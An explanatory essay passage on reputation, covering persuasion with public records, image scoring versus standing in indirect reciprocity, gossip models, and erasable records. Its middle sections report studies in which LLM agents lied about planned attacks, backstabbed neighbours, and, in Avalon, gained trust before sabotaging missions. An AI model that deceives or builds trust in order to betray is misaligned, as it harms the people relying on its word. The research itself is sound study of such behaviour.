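However patient it is, the firm can't average more than 1/3 this way. It will recommend bad projects at random only if it is indifferent between lying and telling the truth about each one. A lie earns 1 immediately, so later mayors must cancel that gain by ignoring the firm for a while. Best and Quigley consider a firm that follows this random policy but, by luck, never lies. It can't earn more than an honest firm, and because it was indifferent every time, lying wouldn't have earned it more either. Lies that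 mayors tolerate for a time therefore produce cycles of trust and distrust, which leave both sides worse off.

In a later draft, Best and Quigley (2017) give the exact conditions under which a patient sender can do as well as one who commits in advance. Receivers must observe the facts perfectly afterwards, and the best policy under commitment must always send the same message for the same fact. The construction firm's preferred policy fails the second condition because it sends different messages about identical bad projects.

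The firm can solve its problem with a coin toss that it sees privately before giving its advice and that everyone sees after the mayor has decided. If the firm recommends bad projects only on heads, later mayors can check that it has kept to this rule and needn't punish it. A patient firm can then average 2/3 while the mayors gain nothing from its advice, so a record can make a sender more credible even if it doesn't make the sender more honest. The abstract of the published article, *Persuasion for the long run*, reports that records with only coarse summary statistics, which are common online, can also support such policies without costly punishment.

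These results depend on what newcomers can observe. Best and Quigley's mayors see everything that happened before their term. Fudenberg and colleagues' customers see only whether the firm kept its promises, though the result still holds if they also see the details of a limited number of past rounds. In *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2024), newcomers see past actions but not the private information behind them. For example, patients might know that a doctor recommends surgery in 30% of cases, but not which patients needed it. The doctor can gain a reputation for how often she recommends surgery but not necessarily for recommending it to the right people. Luo and Wolitzky identify conditions under which such a reputation is still as valuable as a commitment.

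### Judging a refusal to help

In models of indirect reciprocity, a donor can give another player a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998), each player has an image score that starts at 0, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. A player with strategy k helps anyone whose score is at least k.

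Nowak and Sigmund simulated 100 players who took part in an average of 2.5 encounters per generation. Helping gave the recipient a benefit of b = 1 and reduced the helper's payoff by c = 0.1. Players with higher payoffs left more offspring. After 166 generations, everyone used k = 0, which means helping strangers and anyone who had helped at least as often as they had refused. When Nowak and Sigmund added random mutations, cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Players who helped everybody gradually replaced the more selective ones, which allowed defectors to return.

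These players knew everyone's score. If players know a recipient's score only with probability q, cooperation requires

q > c ÷ b

With the costs and benefits in the simulation, q would have to be above 10%. This is a minimum, because players also need enough encounters to benefit from a good score.

Image scoring treats every refusal as bad, whatever the reason. Suppose c is 1, b is 3, and Ann, Bob and Carol all start with a score of 0. Bob selfishly refuses to help Ann. Carol then refuses to help Bob because he refused Ann. Finally, Carol needs help from Ann, who knows about both refusals.

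| | Image scoring with k = 0 | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob after refusing Ann | Score of −1 | Bad standing |
| Carol after refusing Bob | Score of −1 | Still in good standing |
| Ann's response to Carol | Refuses, so her own score falls to −1 | Helps |
| Carol's total if she refuses Bob | 0 | 3 |
| Carol's total if she helps Bob | −1 + 3 = 2 | −1 + 3 = 2 |

Under image scoring, one selfish act leaves all three players with bad scores. Carol would have done better to help Bob, but then nobody would have punished him. Under the standing rule, a player loses good standing only by refusing somebody in good standing, so Carol can punish Bob without harming her reputation. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* credits this rule to Sugden and cites an analysis by Ohtsuki and Iwasa in which standing strategies usually did better than scoring.

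Standing requires more information than image scoring. As *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* explains, image scoring uses only first-order information, such as whether Carol helped. Standing also uses second-order information about the person she refused. If Dave sees Carol refuse Bob but hasn't heard what Bob did to Ann, he will wrongly lower Carol's standing.

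Carol's motives don't matter under the standing rule either. It excuses her whether she wanted to punish Bob or never helps anyone and was glad of the excuse. An observer can tell these apart only by seeing how she treats someone in good standing.

People may not judge refusals this way. Milinski and colleagues tested the two rules by putting in each group a player secretly instructed to refuse to help others. Tewolde and colleagues cite this work as evidence that simpler, first-order rules describe human behaviour better.

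### Language models that can see a stranger's past

CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, tested models in four social dilemmas and found that cooperation weakened when partners changed. The models were told to maximise their own points, and in the versions with several rounds, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Models with a fixed partner saw what had happened in the last three rounds. Models with changing partners saw each new partner's recent history and, in a fuller version, how that partner's earlier partners had behaved, which is the kind of information standing requires.

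The scores below run from 0, the payoff when everyone defects, to 1, the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| One-shot | 0.07 |
| Same partner | 0.59 |
| Changing partners, with their recent history | 0.32 |
| Changing partners, with the fuller history | 0.23 |

In the one-shot games, only the older GPT-4o still cooperated often. Tewolde and colleagues prove that selfish players could sustain full cooperation in every version with several rounds, so changing partners didn't make cooperation irrational. It affected some models more than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning fell from 0.65 with a fixed partner to 0.20 with changing ones, while Qwen3-30B fell only from 0.54 to 0.40. The fuller history didn't seem to help, but scores varied so much between games that the difference between 0.32 and 0.23 may be due to chance.

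The models used these histories mainly to punish. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. A selfish player has little reason to build a good record if it brings less cooperation than having no record. People may behave differently, since Tewolde and colleagues note that participants in the most similar human experiment tended to give more under indirect than direct reciprocity.

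The June 2026 study *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* tested whether a record of truthfulness makes agents more honest. It placed twenty GPT-5-mini agents in a network, each with about five neighbours. For up to 40 turns, the agents built industry and armies, attacked each other and drew on a shared natural resource. If it ran out, everybody lost. Agents could announce their next attack, and in some runs they saw how well each neighbour's past announcements had matched its actions.

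About 44% of announcements were false when the prompt didn't mention lying, and 65% when it allowed lying. The records hardly changed the overall rate of false announcements. They made backstabbing (promising peace and then attacking) rarer, although it never exceeded about 2% of announcements. The share of runs that ended in extinction fell from 13% to zero.

The records may have had little effect on lying because they measured only whether words matched actions. An agent that threatened an attack and then held back looked as untruthful as one that promised peace and then attacked, though only the second harmed its neighbour. Image scoring has a similar flaw, since it treats justified and selfish refusals the same way.

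A reputation can also become misleading when a player's goals change. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had GPT-5.1 agents play repeated games of *The Resistance: Avalon*. In the five-player version, three good players try to complete missions, while two evil players secretly try to make them fail. Players debate and vote on who joins each mission. The agents drew new roles for every game. After each game, they learned everyone's role and wrote notes about each other, which they could consult in later games.

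In one series, the same five agents played 50 games. Ellawela counted positive words such as "trustworthy" in the agents' notes on the first 20. In the remaining games, the two most praised agents got 150 places on mission teams, 46% more than the 103 that went to the two least praised. The difference was 38% when places that agents gave themselves were excluded.

This trust had little basis, because an agent's earlier roles did not affect its current one. Some agents may have earned more praise just because they drew good roles more often. The notes described Bob as "straightforward" 27 times after games he played as good and never after games he played as evil. One agent warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap". With only five agents, other differences between them could also explain the result.

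Ellawela also found that evil players sometimes let early missions succeed to gain trust before sabotaging later ones. They did this in 9 of 12 games when the model used medium or high reasoning effort. At low effort, they did it in none of the 6 games in the same comparison, but in 27 of 76 other five-player games. More reasoning seems to encourage this tactic, but the samples are too small to estimate by how much.

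### Gossip among agents who sometimes lie

Unlike the records discussed so far, gossip may be inaccurate. In *Information and Agreement in the Reputation Game Simulation*, Kainz, Bœhm and colleagues (2022) simulated 50 agents who spent 300 rounds talking about how honest they and others were. Each agent told the truth with a fixed frequency, ranging from never to always. To make its lies believable, an agent used theory of mind to estimate what the listener already thought, then exaggerated slightly, making itself and its friends sound more honest and its enemies less so.

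The listener uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that a message is honest, from the speaker's reputation and from evidence such as how surprising the message is and whether the speaker blushes. Suppose Carol gossips to Ann about Bob. Ann thinks Carol tells the truth 60% of the time, and the evidence is twice as likely if Carol is being honest as if she is lying. The probability that her message is honest is then 0.6 × 2 ÷ (0.6 × 2 + 0.4), or 75%. Ann uses this figure to decide how much to believe the gossip and to revise her opinion of Carol.

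Agents usually judged the honesty of those they talked to fairly well, with most average opinions within 10 percentage points of the truth. Across the whole group, they tended to underrate honest agents and overrate dishonest ones, partly because agents with little information stay close to 50%. But they began to underrate others once true honesty reached about 35%, which suggests that they were too suspicious overall. Kainz and colleagues conclude that gossip damages other people's reputations more easily than lies improve one's own.

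Some of the most honest agents ended up with reputations as liars. The most extreme liars had better reputations on average than agents who told the truth about 8% of the time. An occasionally honest agent may admit something unflattering about itself, and listeners treat such confessions as certainly true. An agent that never tells the truth never confesses, so it can maintain a completely false image.

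Agents could also agree and still be wrong. If Carol and Dave both tell Ann that Bob cheats, Ann needs to know where they heard it. Suppose she starts out 50% sure that he does, and each report is three times as likely if he cheats as if he doesn't. Two independent reports would raise her estimate to 90%. If Carol and Dave are both repeating what Eve told them, Ann has in effect heard one report, and her estimate should be 75%.

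### New names and exploited reputations

A cheat can also escape a bad reputation by changing his name or deleting complaints. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) models a player who can easily erase bad entries from his record. New partners then learn little from the absence of complaints, but they can still consider the length of his good record. If Bob cheats in his tenth deal and erases it, Carol sees nine good deals instead of ten. If new partners think he might be an honest type, they trust a longer record more, so a patient opportunist still has a reason to build one. If Bob took a new name, he would lose all nine good deals. But relying on the length of records also makes it harder for honest beginners to win trust, because they have no record yet.

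*Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) models a patient player facing newcomers who remember only a limited number of past rounds. In this model, the player never gains by exploiting a good reputation, waiting until people forget and then rebuilding it. Even very short memories can therefore give him a reason to behave well in some games. But if he does exploit his reputation, he has no plan to rebuild it, so his victims can't rely on his concern for his future reputation to protect them.

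How fast news travels also matters. In the opening example, Bob earned 12 points on average by always cooperating. If every partner learned of his first defection by the next round, always defecting would earn him only 8. If he could cheat two more partners before the news spread, always defecting would earn him 13.25. A partner who stayed with him would know after the first round.
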